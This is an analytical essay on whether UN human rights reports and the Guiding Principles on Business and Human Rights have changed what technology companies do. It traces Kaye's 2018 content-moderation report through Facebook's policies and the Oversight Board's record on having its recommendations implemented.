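# Do UN Human Rights Reports and Guidance Change What Technology Companies Do?

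## What the United Nations asks of companies, and with what authority

The United Nations cannot regulate companies. Its human rights treaties place duties on governments, and companies answer to the national laws of the places where they operate. UN bodies still address businesses directly, including the technology companies that decide what people may post online, how private their messages are and which governments can buy surveillance tools. Independent experts write reports and letters about these companies, and the UN's permanent human rights staff publish guidance for them. Both groups rely on the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which sets out how a business should avoid harming people's rights. Companies have no legal duty to follow any of these documents. Whether they have changed their behavior anyway is relevant to artificial intelligence, where the developers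 of the most capable models have made public safety promises that are not legally binding either.

### The experts, the staff and the investigators

The independent experts, known collectively as "special procedures", work for the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states that meets in Geneva. Each expert or group has a mandate from the Council to monitor a subject or a country. Northeastern University School of Law's *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026) counts 46 thematic and 13 country mandates after the March 2026 session. Individual experts usually have the title Special Rapporteur. Some mandates go to a working group of five, one from each UN region. The experts who matter most to technology companies are the Special Rapporteurs on freedom of expression and on privacy, and the Working Group on business and human rights.

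Candidates for Special Rapporteur apply to the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). A committee of five Council representatives recommends names, and the Council's President makes the appointment with the members' approval. *Independent Human Rights Experts* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that the experts serve for at most six years, receive no UN salary and are not UN staff. They serve in a personal capacity. A Special Rapporteur's criticism of a company is one expert's judgment, and neither the Council's member states nor the UN as a whole has voted for it.

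Most of these experts' output is written. A thematic report covers one subject across many countries. In 2015, for example, David Kaye, then Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended in a report on encryption that companies stop blocking or limiting encrypted messages. A country report follows a visit to one state. A communication is a letter that puts allegations to a government or a company and asks for a reply. Most of these letters become public after 60 days, and those about a law or policy after 48 hours. The experts also issue press releases and other statements. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025), in 2024 they submitted 181 reports, made 57 country visits, issued 500 media items and sent 665 communications. The letters went to 124 states and 145 non-state actors, a category that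 includes companies and other organisations.

A Special Rapporteur cannot subpoena documents or witnesses, impose fines or bring a case in court. A country visit requires the government's invitation, and at the end of 2024 sixteen states had received requests and accepted none. Companies are even harder to inspect. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, recounts in *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law* (2025) that Kaye announced an interest in "company visits" in 2016 and later went to Silicon Valley, but to research a report rather than to conduct a formal inspection. Shany also points out that the special procedures are one of many checks on a state, alongside treaty committees, regional human rights courts and the state's own constitution. Most of those other checks do not apply to technology companies, or apply only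 in part, so a Rapporteur's letter to a company is backed by far fewer other institutions.

OHCHR gives the Special Rapporteurs administrative support but, unlike them, its staff are UN employees under the High Commissioner. It also writes its own reports when the Council requests them, including a 2022 report on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. That report followed a two-day expert consultation and 37 written submissions, and it drew on B-Tech, OHCHR's project of guidance for the technology sector. OHCHR can advise and persuade companies but, like the Rapporteurs, cannot penalise them.

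The Council also sets up investigations, such as fact-finding missions and commissions of inquiry, into particular governments or conflicts. At its March 2026 session it extended four of them for a year, on Belarus, South Sudan, Syria and Ukraine. A thematic Rapporteur, by contrast, follows one subject around the world. The investigators examine a company's conduct only if it was part of the events, as Facebook's was for the fact-finding mission on Myanmar that the Council created in 2017. They cannot convict or fine anyone either, though prosecutors and courts elsewhere may use their evidence.

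Money limits all of this work. OHCHR officials told GAO that the UN's regular budget should pay for support staff and two ten-day country visits a year for each mandate. In 2026 cost-cutting halved the visits and cut working group sessions by a third or more, according to a joint statement published by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR, 2026), a Geneva advocacy organisation. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) reported that the General Assembly changed a longstanding rule that June to ease the UN's cash shortage, but that severe problems remain. The experts' written output has shrunk less than their travel. They presented 133 reports to the Council in 2024 and 118 in 2025, according to ISHR's *Letter to UN Member States on Special Procedures reporting* (2026).

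### The Guiding Principles

The 31 Guiding Principles, each with a commentary, are the work of John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist who held a special procedures mandate on business from 2005 to 2011. The Council endorsed them unanimously on 16 June 2011. They apply to every business, whatever its size, sector or ownership. They have three pillars: states must protect people against abuses by third parties, including companies; companies should respect human rights; and people harmed by a company should have access to remedy, through courts or by other routes.

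The use of "must" for states and "should" for companies is deliberate, because human rights treaties already bind states. Respecting rights means avoiding infringements and dealing with those that occur. A company has no general duty to promote rights, and charitable work does not offset harm done elsewhere in the business. These rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration, the two main UN covenants and the International Labour Organization's core labour principles. A company should respect them even where the local government does not. Where local law makes full respect impossible, it should respect them as far as it can and be able to show its efforts.

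The practical steps begin with a public policy commitment, approved at the most senior level and built into the company's operating procedures. Next comes human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding out whom the business may harm, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked and reporting on it. Companies' routine risk assessments mainly cover risks to the company, whereas human rights due diligence has to cover risks to other people. Companies should start it early and repeat it, for instance before entering a market, launching a product or changing a policy, and they should consult the people likely to be affected. A company that cannot deal with every problem at once should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it.

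Tracking should use suitable indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company. Reports should give outsiders enough information to judge whether the response was adequate, and companies with severe risks should report formally. A company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. It should also run or join a complaints procedure that affected people can use directly.

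Much of this list concerns process. A company could adopt a policy, commission an assessment and publish a report each year while selling the same product to the same customers. That would fall short of the Principles, since Principle 19 calls for "appropriate action" on the findings and the Principles' stated aim is tangible results for affected people. But no UN inspector checks whether companies comply, and the commentary mentions independent verification only as a way to make a company's report more credible.

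### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a company should do about a harm depends on how the company is connected to it. Suppose a cloud provider sells services to an interior ministry that jails its critics. If the provider's staff copy the ministry's files on residents and sell them, the provider causes the harm to the residents' privacy. If the ministry orders a tool that ranks people by their contacts with known critics, and the provider's engineers build and tune it, the provider contributes to the arrests that follow. If the ministry only rents standard storage and uses its own software to choose whom to arrest, the provider's service is directly linked to the arrests through a business relationship, but the provider has not contributed to them.

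In the case of the stolen files, the provider should stop the practice and make good the damage. In the case of the ranking tool, it should end its own contribution, cooperate in remedy and use whatever leverage it has over the ministry to reduce the remaining harm. Leverage is the ability to change the wrongdoer's behaviour. In the case of the storage contract, the United Nations commentary says "the situation is more complex". The provider need not compensate anyone, but it should use its leverage and try to gain more if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing how severe the abuse is, how much the business depends on the customer and whether its departure would itself hurt people.

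Whether a company has a duty of remedy therefore depends on whether it contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. Principle 19 contains no test for when an ordinary service becomes a contribution, so it is unclear whether it would be enough that the provider knew about the arrests or gave the ministry technical support. The Council also created no tribunal to decide such cases. In practice a company usually classifies its own conduct first, and it has an interest in concluding that it was only linked, because that category carries no duty of remedy.

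### Soft law, and how Ruggie expected it to work

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law, meaning that a public body states a norm but attaches no legal obligation or penalty. The Guiding Principles include a disclaimer that they create no new obligations in international law, though parts of them restate duties that states already have. The corporate responsibility to respect rights does not restate an existing legal duty, and Ruggie traced it to "basic expectations of society". A company that ignores it may still break a national statute, but the legal obligation then comes from the statute.

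Earlier attempts to set stricter rules had failed. Governments began negotiating a UN code of conduct for multinationals in the mid-1970s and gave up a decade later. In 2003 a UN expert sub-commission approved a set of "Norms" that would have given companies nearly the same range of human rights duties as states. Business opposed them vehemently, and the Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor, rejected them. That defeat led to the mandate that John Ruggie took up in 2005. Ruggie (2014), in *Global Governance and "New Governance Theory"*, recalled the post as "soft power at its softest", unpaid, with no independent authority and at first no budget or staff. He did not seek a treaty because he saw no agreement even on what the problem was, and because no government was about to subordinate its corporate, investment and trade law to the whole list of human rights.

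Ruggie expected the Principles to work through three systems that already shape corporate conduct: public law and policy; pressure from campaigners, unions and affected communities; and corporate governance, which is how a company runs itself. Within corporate governance, he focused on risk management because risk managers already add up risks across the whole corporate group. In law, a parent company and its subsidiaries are separate persons, and the parent is generally not liable for wrongs that a foreign subsidiary commits. Human rights due diligence could therefore reach subsidiaries that a lawsuit against the parent could not. Ruggie reasoned that if all three systems used the same standard, each could make up for weaknesses in the others, and change would accumulate. On this view, the dispute over voluntary versus mandatory rules was a distraction, and Ruggie (2015), in *Life in the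 Global Public Domain*, wrote that he had rejected that dichotomy from the outset.

Other bodies have put the text into their own rules, which gives this account some support. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) copied it almost word for word into the human rights chapter of its guidelines for multinationals. Those guidelines come with National Contact Points, government offices that hear complaints about companies and typically offer mediation; Ruggie counted 42 participating states in 2014. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, put core concepts from the Principles into its lending standards, which other banks follow, so a company's access to project finance could depend on them. Ruggie was assessing his own work, though he acknowledged that several of these successes were luck and others only partial. Adoption by standard-setters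 also doesn't show that companies treated anyone differently.

Critics object, in Shany's summary, that the design relies too much on voluntary compliance, that the corporate responsibility has no identifiable legal source, and that the means of inducing companies to meet it are weak. States have been negotiating a binding treaty since 2014, but its prospects are uncertain. Even the 2023 draft would require states to legislate for companies and would not place duties on companies directly under international law.

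Frontier AI commitments are another kind of non-binding promise. Developers of the most capable AI models say publicly how they will test and secure those models, what they will disclose and in what circumstances they would stop, as companies did at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul summit in 2024. The main difference from the UN texts is that companies sign these commitments, while the UN texts address companies that have signed nothing. If a developer breaks its commitment, critics therefore do not first have to argue that the standard applies to it. But a signatory usually has a say in the wording and can limit its promises to what it already intended to do. A developer that does not sign has promised nothing, while the Guiding Principles cover every business. The difference is smaller for companies that have since written the Principles into their own policies. Apple's human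 rights policy, for example, describes the company's approach as based on them.

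## How a non-binding text can change a company, and how to tell

A company that writes the Guiding Principles into its policy, as Apple did, may do so to answer critics, satisfy a lender, win a contract or prepare for a coming law, or because its lawyers think the Principles are sensible. The wording would be much the same in every case, so to find out whether a UN text changed anything, a researcher needs to know who could have used it and what evidence their use would leave.

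### What soft law lacks and what it makes easier

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt a definition of hard and soft law from the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. It rests on obligation (whether a rule legally binds), precision (how exactly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (whether a court or other third party may interpret and enforce it). Law becomes softer as any of these weakens. The Guiding Principles are soft on obligation and delegation. Their precision is uneven, because the steps of due diligence are fairly detailed but the line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is vague.

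Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it brings heavier penalties or does more damage to reputation, and courts can settle arguments about what the promise means. Soft law is easier to negotiate and adapt, and governments may aim higher when they do not have to worry about enforcement. People outside government can also use it directly, which matters most here because no technology company is a party to the Guiding Principles. Any effect has to come from people who take up the text and press a company to follow it, or from people who already work there.

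In *The Social Construction of the UN Guiding Principles*, Ruggie (2017) describes the corporate responsibility to respect rights as a social norm, a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor behaves. A company that claims to meet the expectation needs systems that let it "know and show" that it does, so outsiders can ask for specific things, such as an assessment or a complaints procedure. Ruggie's evidence that the norm exists is that companies and others acknowledge it. But acknowledging a norm takes little effort, so a company's acknowledgement is weak evidence of how it behaves.

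### Who could carry the text into a company

Bad publicity is the most familiar route. A UN report describes what a company did, journalists and campaigners repeat it with the UN's name attached, and managers change course because they fear losing customers, recruits or political goodwill. If this happened, the change should come soon after the publicity, address the practices that drew attention, and be larger at companies with well-known consumer brands than at those that sell only to governments. Publicity was evidently enough to change Nike and Shell without the Guiding Principles. After campaigns in the 1990s against conditions in its overseas suppliers' factories, Nike set up a corporate responsibility department, a supplier code and factory audits. Shell added support for human rights to its business principles after an outcry in 1995, when Nigeria's military government hanged the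 activist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others and the company declined to use its influence. A UN text would have to add something to publicity, most plausibly a standard that critics can cite without having to justify it themselves.

Employees can also use the text in arguments with colleagues. A lawyer who wants a risky contract reviewed can point out that the UN standard recommends a review and that the company has publicly endorsed the standard. If managers agree, they approve a rule, a budget or a new post. The International Bar Association has encouraged this by publishing guidance on what the Principles mean for lawyers who advise companies. The best evidence would be memos, minutes and accounts from former staff, but most of these stay confidential, so researchers often have to rely on surveys. When a Norwegian consultancy surveyed corporate members of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary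 UN programme for businesses, two-thirds reported that the Compact was driving their sustainability work. But these companies had chosen to join and had a reason to justify their membership.

Investors and lenders can add the standard to their criteria, ask a company for evidence that it complies, and refuse a loan or vote against management if the evidence is poor. Loan agreements and shareholder resolutions record these steps. If this pressure works, companies that need outside capital should change more than those that do not. The International Finance Corporation, whose lending standards draw on the Principles, may require due diligence from clients in high-risk settings. Banks that follow its criteria provide about three-quarters of the world's project lending, according to Ruggie. But project loans mostly fund mines, power plants and the like, and software companies seldom need them.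 Shareholders also have little power over a company whose founder controls most of the votes. Lenders have their own interests in how the Principles are interpreted. In 2017 a group of banks that included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS argued that the Principles gave investment banks very limited responsibility for what clients did with their loans. The UN Working Group, Ruggie and 38 campaign organisations objected.

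A large customer can put the standard into a tender, so that suppliers have to meet it to win the contract. Tender documents and contract clauses would show this. FIFA, football's world governing body, did something similar with countries that want to host the World Cup. In 2014 it faced criticism over Russia's anti-gay law and the treatment of migrant workers in Qatar, the next two hosts. Ruggie and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, wrote to FIFA's president recommending the Guiding Principles. FIFA asked Ruggie for a report, adopted a human rights policy and began including human rights criteria in its bidding requirements. Government customers of technology companies may want the opposite, since an interior ministry buying software to track its critics is unlikely to demand that suppliers protect those critics' privacy.

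Hardening occurs when a statute, contract or court judgment adopts a non-binding norm. According to Ruggie, the laws that drew on the Principles' due diligence provisions include the UK's Modern Slavery Act and a 2017 French law that makes companies liable for injuries resulting from the lack of an effective plan. The European Union followed with a due diligence directive in 2024. Hardening is easier to trace than the other routes because bills and committee reports are public and often cite their sources. If hardening is what changes companies, they should change around the date the duty takes effect, or shortly before. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Shell's British parent company had a case to answer over harm allegedly done by its Nigerian subsidiary, but such a ruling is evidence of UN influence only if the judges relied on the UN text.

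These routes can reinforce one another, as Ruggie hoped they would. A scandal may lead to a law, and an employee may win an internal argument because an investor has just asked the same question. But, as Ruggie acknowledges, each intermediary has its own priorities, so the standard that reaches the company is rarely identical to the one the UN endorsed.

### The case that soft law delays regulation

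Sceptics argue that voluntary standards can relieve pressure on companies instead of adding to it. Muchlinski (2021), in *The Impact of the UN Guiding Principles on Business Attitudes*, finds a consistent business strategy going back to the 1970s. While governments were negotiating the UN code of conduct for multinationals, business representatives worked above all to keep it from becoming binding, and they promoted the milder OECD guidelines as the model. In the 1990s companies accepted that their operations could be linked to human rights violations but preferred their own codes. Muchlinski calls the period since 2011 one of "institutionalized voluntarism", in which companies accept more procedures but still avoid full international liability. On this account, business supported the Guiding Principles partly because they posed little threat to it.

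Human Rights Watch made the same complaint more bluntly in *Without Rules* (2013), an essay in its annual World Report. It argued that the Principles could not require companies to do anything, and that they might entrench companies' and many governments' preference for unenforceable commitments. Ruggie replied in *Progress in Corporate Accountability* (2013) that the Council's endorsement had marked only "the end of the beginning".

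Some experimental evidence supports the sceptics. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials in the United States responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Full participation, which supporters of a voluntary standard usually count as success, can therefore make a law less likely. However, the experiments concerned only environmental rules, and they measured what people wanted from government, not what legislatures passed. In the theoretical model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes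 delays.

The Guiding Principles could have delayed binding rules only if such rules were achievable in 2011. Ruggie, with the defeat of the 2003 Norms in mind, thought they were not. Muchlinski, despite his criticism, agrees that insisting on binding duties would probably have failed. Human Rights Watch (2011) pointed out that the International Labour Organization adopted a binding treaty on domestic workers on the day the Council endorsed the Principles, over the opposition of some businesses and governments. But that treaty covers one group of workers and puts its duties on states, so it is weak evidence that governments would have accepted a treaty covering every company and every right.

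The French and EU laws show that the Principles did not prevent regulation everywhere, and many large companies have publicly supported mandatory due diligence. The laws might still have come sooner without a voluntary standard. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, but a delaying effect would leave evidence, such as lobbyists citing the Principles against a bill or ministers citing them as a reason to wait.

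### Paper, procedure and conduct

A company can respond to a UN text by changing what it says (a change on paper), its internal process (a change in procedure), or what it does to the people affected (a change in conduct). The cloud provider that serves an interior ministry, for example, changes on paper when it publishes a policy that promises to respect human rights. It changes in procedure when a committee has to review every government contract and can refuse one. It changes in conduct when it stops maintaining the tool that the ministry uses to choose whom to arrest.

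A change at one level does not guarantee a change at the next. The committee may approve every contract it sees. A company can also change its conduct without putting anything in writing, for example by quietly letting a contract lapse. Even a change in conduct may not help the residents if the ministry buys the same tool from another supplier.

Most published evidence concerns companies' written policies and procedures, largely because outsiders can see these. Researchers can collect, date and compare policies and annual reports across hundreds of firms. To measure conduct, they would need customer contracts, moderation records or logs of who received whose data, along with accounts from people who may be in prison or afraid to talk. Companies treat most of these records as confidential, and few kept the earlier figures needed for comparison. The Guiding Principles also mostly recommend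 processes, so checking whether a company follows them naturally means checking its procedures.

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scored 229 large companies in 2020 on what they disclosed, and Muchlinski cites it as evidence that companies do not live up to their declared support for due diligence. Human Rights Watch argued in *Moving from Guidance to Compliance*, its advice to the UN Working Group, that support from companies and governments means little unless it leads to changes in practice that reduce abuse. Even changes to procedure were modest at first. Shift, a non-profit that Ruggie chaired, found that companies' use of the Principles was spreading but still partial.

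### What would have happened anyway

A company can meet a standard without having been influenced by it. Shaffer and Pollack borrow the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance (behaviour matches a rule) and effectiveness (the rule caused the behaviour). A messaging service that encrypted its users' messages for commercial reasons complies with a later UN recommendation to allow encryption, but the recommendation had no effect on it. A text can also move a company closer to a standard that it still fails to meet.

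To judge whether a UN text changed what a company did, a researcher has to estimate what the company would have done without it. This is difficult because the text is seldom the only pressure on the company. Special Rapporteurs tend to write about companies that are already in trouble, and they draw on the work of journalists and campaigners. By the time a report appears, the company may also face employee protests and a bill in parliament. For instance, Microsoft's 2025 decision to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit followed press investigations and staff protests as well as a UN expert's report.

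Comparing companies can remove some of these other causes. Take an invented example. A benchmark scores companies from 0 to 100 on human rights. Over five years, companies that adopted a policy based on a UN text rise from an average of 30 to 45, and companies that did not adopt one rise from 20 to 33. An advocate of the policy could truthfully report a gain of 15 points among adopters. But the other companies gained 13 points without it, perhaps because the whole industry faced the same scandals and the same new laws. The difference between the groups is

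(45 − 30) − (33 − 20) = 15 − 13 = 2 points.

Even those 2 points may have nothing to do with the policy. Companies chose whether to adopt it, and the adopters started 10 points ahead. They may have been larger, more exposed to criticism or better staffed, any of which could have made them improve faster. Some may have adopted the policy because they were already planning improvements. The calculation assumes that without the policy both groups would have gained the same number of points, which can be checked by comparing their scores over several earlier years. If the adopters' lead was already growing by 2 points every five years, the policy added nothing.

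The scoring can also mislead. If the benchmark awards 2 points for publishing a human rights policy, the whole difference may come from adopting the policy. In proportional terms, the companies without the policy improved more, since their score rose by 65 per cent and the adopters' by 50 per cent.

The estimate can also be too low. If the UN text led campaigners to press every company in the industry, or led non-adopters to copy their rivals, then it caused part of the 13-point gain, and subtracting that gain would hide a real effect. Studies of the UN Global Compact face the same difficulties, because companies choose whether to join.

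### Testing a single case

Often a researcher has only one company that changed after one report, and no group to compare it with. Political scientists study such cases by process tracing, which tests explanations of a case against detailed evidence from inside it. Mahoney, a specialist in the method, says the researcher must establish that the supposed cause took place, that the outcome occurred, and that the one caused the other.

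The order of events is the easiest thing to check, and it can rule out an explanation. Ruggie lists the US Dodd-Frank Act, with its rules on minerals from conflict zones, among the places where human rights due diligence was taken up. But Congress passed that law in July 2010, eleven months before the Council endorsed the Guiding Principles, so the endorsed text cannot have influenced it. Ruggie's 2008 framework, on which the Principles built, could have. With companies, publication dates can mislead, because the UN does not publish a Special Rapporteur's letters at once and a company may act on one before the public knows it exists.

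A company's citation of the UN text is also evidence that the text influenced it, especially if the citation appears in a document from the time of the decision. Researchers call strong evidence of this kind a "smoking gun". According to BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, finding such evidence strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find it only weakens the explanation. A public citation is weaker evidence than an internal one, because a company may prefer to credit the United Nations rather than admit that it was responding to embarrassing press coverage.

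A researcher can then look at similar companies that the UN did not write to. If they made the same change at the same time, a common cause such as a new law becomes more likely, although they may have read the report and acted before receiving a letter themselves. If only the company that received the letter changed, the case for UN influence is stronger, but the UN may have written to that company because of a scandal, which could itself explain the difference.

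Finally, the researcher should check whether the change is still in place a year or more later, once press coverage has faded. If the company has dropped it, the UN text may still have prompted the change, but the effect lasted only as long as the pressure did.

FIFA's case does fairly well on these tests. Its policy came after the 2014 letter and after a report it had requested from Ruggie, who wrote the Principles. The requirements that UEFA, European football's governing body, later issued for Euro 2024 name the Principles directly, but UEFA acted because FIFA had, so it is not an independent comparison. Ruggie described the change in 2017, when it was too early to tell whether it would last, and he was describing his own work. The criticism over Qatar and Russia probably explains why FIFA acted, and the Guiding Principles explain the form its response took. Rival explanations do not always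 exclude each other, as Collier (2011) notes in a 2019 addendum to a standard guide to process tracing.

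## What companies wrote into their rules after UN reports on online speech

Online speech is a good place to look for the influence of UN texts because social media companies publish their content rules and often explain why they change them. Readers can compare the rules before and after a Special Rapporteur's report and read the companies' own accounts of where their wording came from.

### Kaye's 2018 report

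Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, proposed that companies base content moderation (deciding which posts to remove, label or leave alone) on human rights law. He visited the headquarters of Facebook, GitHub, Google, Reddit, Twitter and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, and spoke with representatives of Microsoft, Line and Yahoo. He also held consultations in Bangkok and Geneva, and his call for written comments drew replies from 21 states and 29 others, only one of which was a company. People at the largest platforms had heard his questions before the report appeared, so any influence it had could have begun before publication.

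As a baseline, Kaye also found that few companies applied human rights principles in their operations, and that most of those that did applied them only to government demands. Most companies did not base their content rules on any body of law. He called the rules on terrorism and "dangerous organizations", including Facebook's, excessively vague. At the time, Facebook and Instagram let users appeal account suspensions but not post removals.

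Kaye wanted companies to write the relevant principles of human rights law into their terms of service. He recommended that they assess the effect on rights before they changed a rule, launched a feature or entered a market, and consult the people likely to be affected. He also wanted them to tell users why a post had been removed, hear appeals, and publish enough data and example cases to form a kind of "case law". When a government demanded a removal, he wanted companies to ask for the demand in writing with its legal basis, read it narrowly and consider a court challenge. He also recommended an independent "social media council" for the whole industry, modelled on the councils that hear complaints against newspapers.

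### One post under the Article 19 test

Kaye's standard comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that 170 states had ratified by 2018. A state that restricts expression has to meet three conditions. The restriction must be set out in a law clear enough for people to know what it forbids (legality). It must aim to protect an interest on the treaty's list, which covers the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals (legitimate aim). It must also help to protect that interest while burdening speech as little as possible (necessity and proportionality). Kaye asked companies to apply the same conditions to their own rules and removals, though he accepted that they could take a platform's size, structure and function into account.

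Facebook removed a post sharing a news article in which a Taliban spokesperson said schools for women and girls would reopen. The company had listed the Taliban as a dangerous organisation, and its rules forbade "praise" of such groups. In 2022 the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook created to review its decisions, overturned the removal.

The removal is hard to justify under the legality condition, because someone sharing the news could not easily have predicted that a report of an official announcement would count as praise. The case for a legitimate aim is stronger, since keeping violent groups from winning support protects other people's lives. But the removal was neither necessary nor proportionate. Readers need to know what the authorities in Kabul say about schools, the article does not recruit anyone, and the company could have left it up or added context.

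Suppose instead that a user celebrates a Taliban bombing and tells readers where to enlist. If the rule clearly forbids recruitment, removal meets all three conditions, since a warning label would not stop anyone from enlisting. A post saying the Taliban deserve credit for reopening the schools is harder to judge. One reviewer may see a political opinion about education policy, and another may see propaganda that makes an armed group look respectable. Both can apply the test in good faith and still disagree, because the conditions set the questions reviewers must answer but not how to weigh the answers.

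### What Twitter and Facebook said

Kaye's report is dated 6 April 2018, and some of the changes he wanted came within weeks. On 23 April YouTube published its first report on removals under its own rules. The next day Facebook released the internal guidelines its moderators used and announced appeals for individual posts, and in May it published its first figures on enforcement. Companies do not build an appeals system or a data series in three weeks, so the published report cannot have prompted these changes. His visits may have helped, but campaigners had been asking for the same things for years, and a German law that had just come into full effect required large platforms to publish regular reports on complaints. Several companies also acted at about the same time, which suggests a shared pressure.

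Executives at Facebook and Twitter did refer to human rights law in public statements in August 2018. That month Apple, Facebook and YouTube took down material by Alex Jones, an American broadcaster of conspiracy theories, and Twitter at first did not. On 9 August, during the dispute, Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president, wrote that the company looked to Article 19 of the covenant for guidance on when to limit speech, although human rights treaties did not bind it. The next day Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, replied to Kaye on Twitter and agreed that the company needed to root its values in human rights law.

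Dorsey's reply comes closest to direct evidence of a Special Rapporteur's influence, since it answered the Rapporteur and adopted his proposal. But it was only a post, and Twitter still had to change its rules. In *Twitter Rules analysis against international standards on freedom of expression*, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 urged Twitter to gather its scattered rules into one document, say when it had last amended them, and distinguish between kinds of hateful speech by severity. It also asked Twitter to drop vague terms such as "violent extremism" and to align its definition of terrorism with one recommended by another Special Rapporteur.

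Facebook went further on paper. In September 2019 it revised the values behind its content rules, the Community Standards, and said it looked to international human rights standards when weighing the public interest in a post against the risk of harm. In March 2021 it adopted a corporate human rights policy that commits it to respect rights as the Guiding Principles set them out. This was a real change from Kaye's baseline. Facebook had belonged for years to the Global Network Initiative, whose members promise to protect users' expression and privacy against government demands, but the new policy covered Facebook's own treatment of users.

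The reason for the change is less clear. Between 2018 and 2021 Facebook faced a scandal over its part in the violence in Myanmar, another over the data firm Cambridge Analytica, and the prospect of regulation in Europe. Any of these would have given it a reason to announce a human rights policy. The UN texts probably explain the policy's form, since the company could have written its own principles, as it had before.

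### The Oversight Board as a carrier of the standard

Human rights law has been applied to Facebook's rules most regularly through the Oversight Board. The idea for the Board did not come from Kaye's report. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, had proposed something like it to the company early in 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg floated a body resembling a supreme court in an interview published four days before the date on Kaye's report. Kaye's council was also meant to cover the whole industry, while the Board covers only Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which belong to Meta (the name Facebook's parent company adopted in 2021). According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, no other platform has set up anything similar.

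Users can appeal Meta's decision on a post to the Board, whose ruling on that post binds the company. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or systems. Meta may reject these recommendations but must respond publicly within 60 days. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has already committed. In 2024 it added $30 million, enough to fund the Board through 2027.

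In its decisions, the Board considers legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality in turn. It cites the Guiding Principles to explain why a company should meet standards written for states, and Special Rapporteurs' reports, including Kaye's, on how to apply them. Sometimes the Board bases a recommendation directly on a UN text. In 2025 it asked Meta to report on its efforts to take account of the law of armed conflict, citing the commentary to Principle 12. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table of the company's responses, lists this request as complete and implemented in part.

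Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", shows the full route from UN criticism to a changed company rule. In 2018 Kaye criticised Facebook's ban on supporting or praising leaders of dangerous organisations as too vague. From its first decisions in January 2021, the Oversight Board held that the same policy failed the legality condition. In 2024 the Board reviewed Meta's presumption that "shaheed" was praise whenever a user applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous people. Meta disclosed that the word caused more removals than any other single word. The Board pointed out that people use it in many ways, some neutral, and recommended removing a post only when it contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta accepted, and the Board's *2024 Annual Report* describes the blanket ban as effectively over.

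The new rule came six years after Kaye's criticism, and the Board could have reached its conclusion from the treaty alone. Kaye's report presented the argument to companies early, and the Board later had the authority to demand an answer.

### What "implemented" means

The Oversight Board tracks its results more carefully than most bodies that give companies advice. In its first year it recorded only whether Meta had agreed to each recommendation. It learned little from this, so in 2021 it set up a committee and hired staff to check whether Meta had carried the recommendations out. *Burden of Proof*, an account of that work by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the Board's own team, explains the categories. A recommendation counts as implemented only if Meta has published information or data that lets the Board confirm it. It counts as partially implemented if Meta has carried out a central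 component and shown that it did. If Meta says it has acted but offers no proof, the recommendation goes into a separate category.

The Board also records when Meta's response addresses something other than what the Board recommended. In 2021, for example, it recommended a report on how Facebook had enforced all of its Community Standards during the pandemic. Meta replied that it would look for ways to communicate its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation, a much narrower subject. After cases like this, the Board began to limit each recommendation to one change and to state in advance what would count as proof that the change had been made.

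The annual report gives the status of the Board's 317 recommendations on 18 August 2025.

| Status | Number | Share of 317 | Change from previous annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% | +15 |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% | +17 |
| In progress | 89 | 28% | +8 |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing practice, without proof | 47 | 15% | +5 |
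| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% | −3 |
| Declined | 34 | 11% | +2 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% | +10 |

The Oversight Board reports that 74 per cent of its recommendations are implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, existing practice, although the rows for those statuses add up to 243, or 77 per cent. The five-year review states that Meta has implemented 75 per cent. On the August 2025 figures, that is true only if work in progress and unproven claims count as implementation. The Board had proof of full or partial implementation for 107 recommendations, about a third, and proof of full implementation for fewer than one in five.

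Many recommendations are recent, so it is fairer to count only closed ones, which Meta has either finished work on or refused. Shiffman and colleagues report that by December 2023 Meta had fully implemented 26 per cent of these and partly implemented 15 per cent. The table above implies 27 and 21 per cent in August 2025, so almost all of the improvement came from partial implementation. The number of recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26, the fastest proportional rise of any category.

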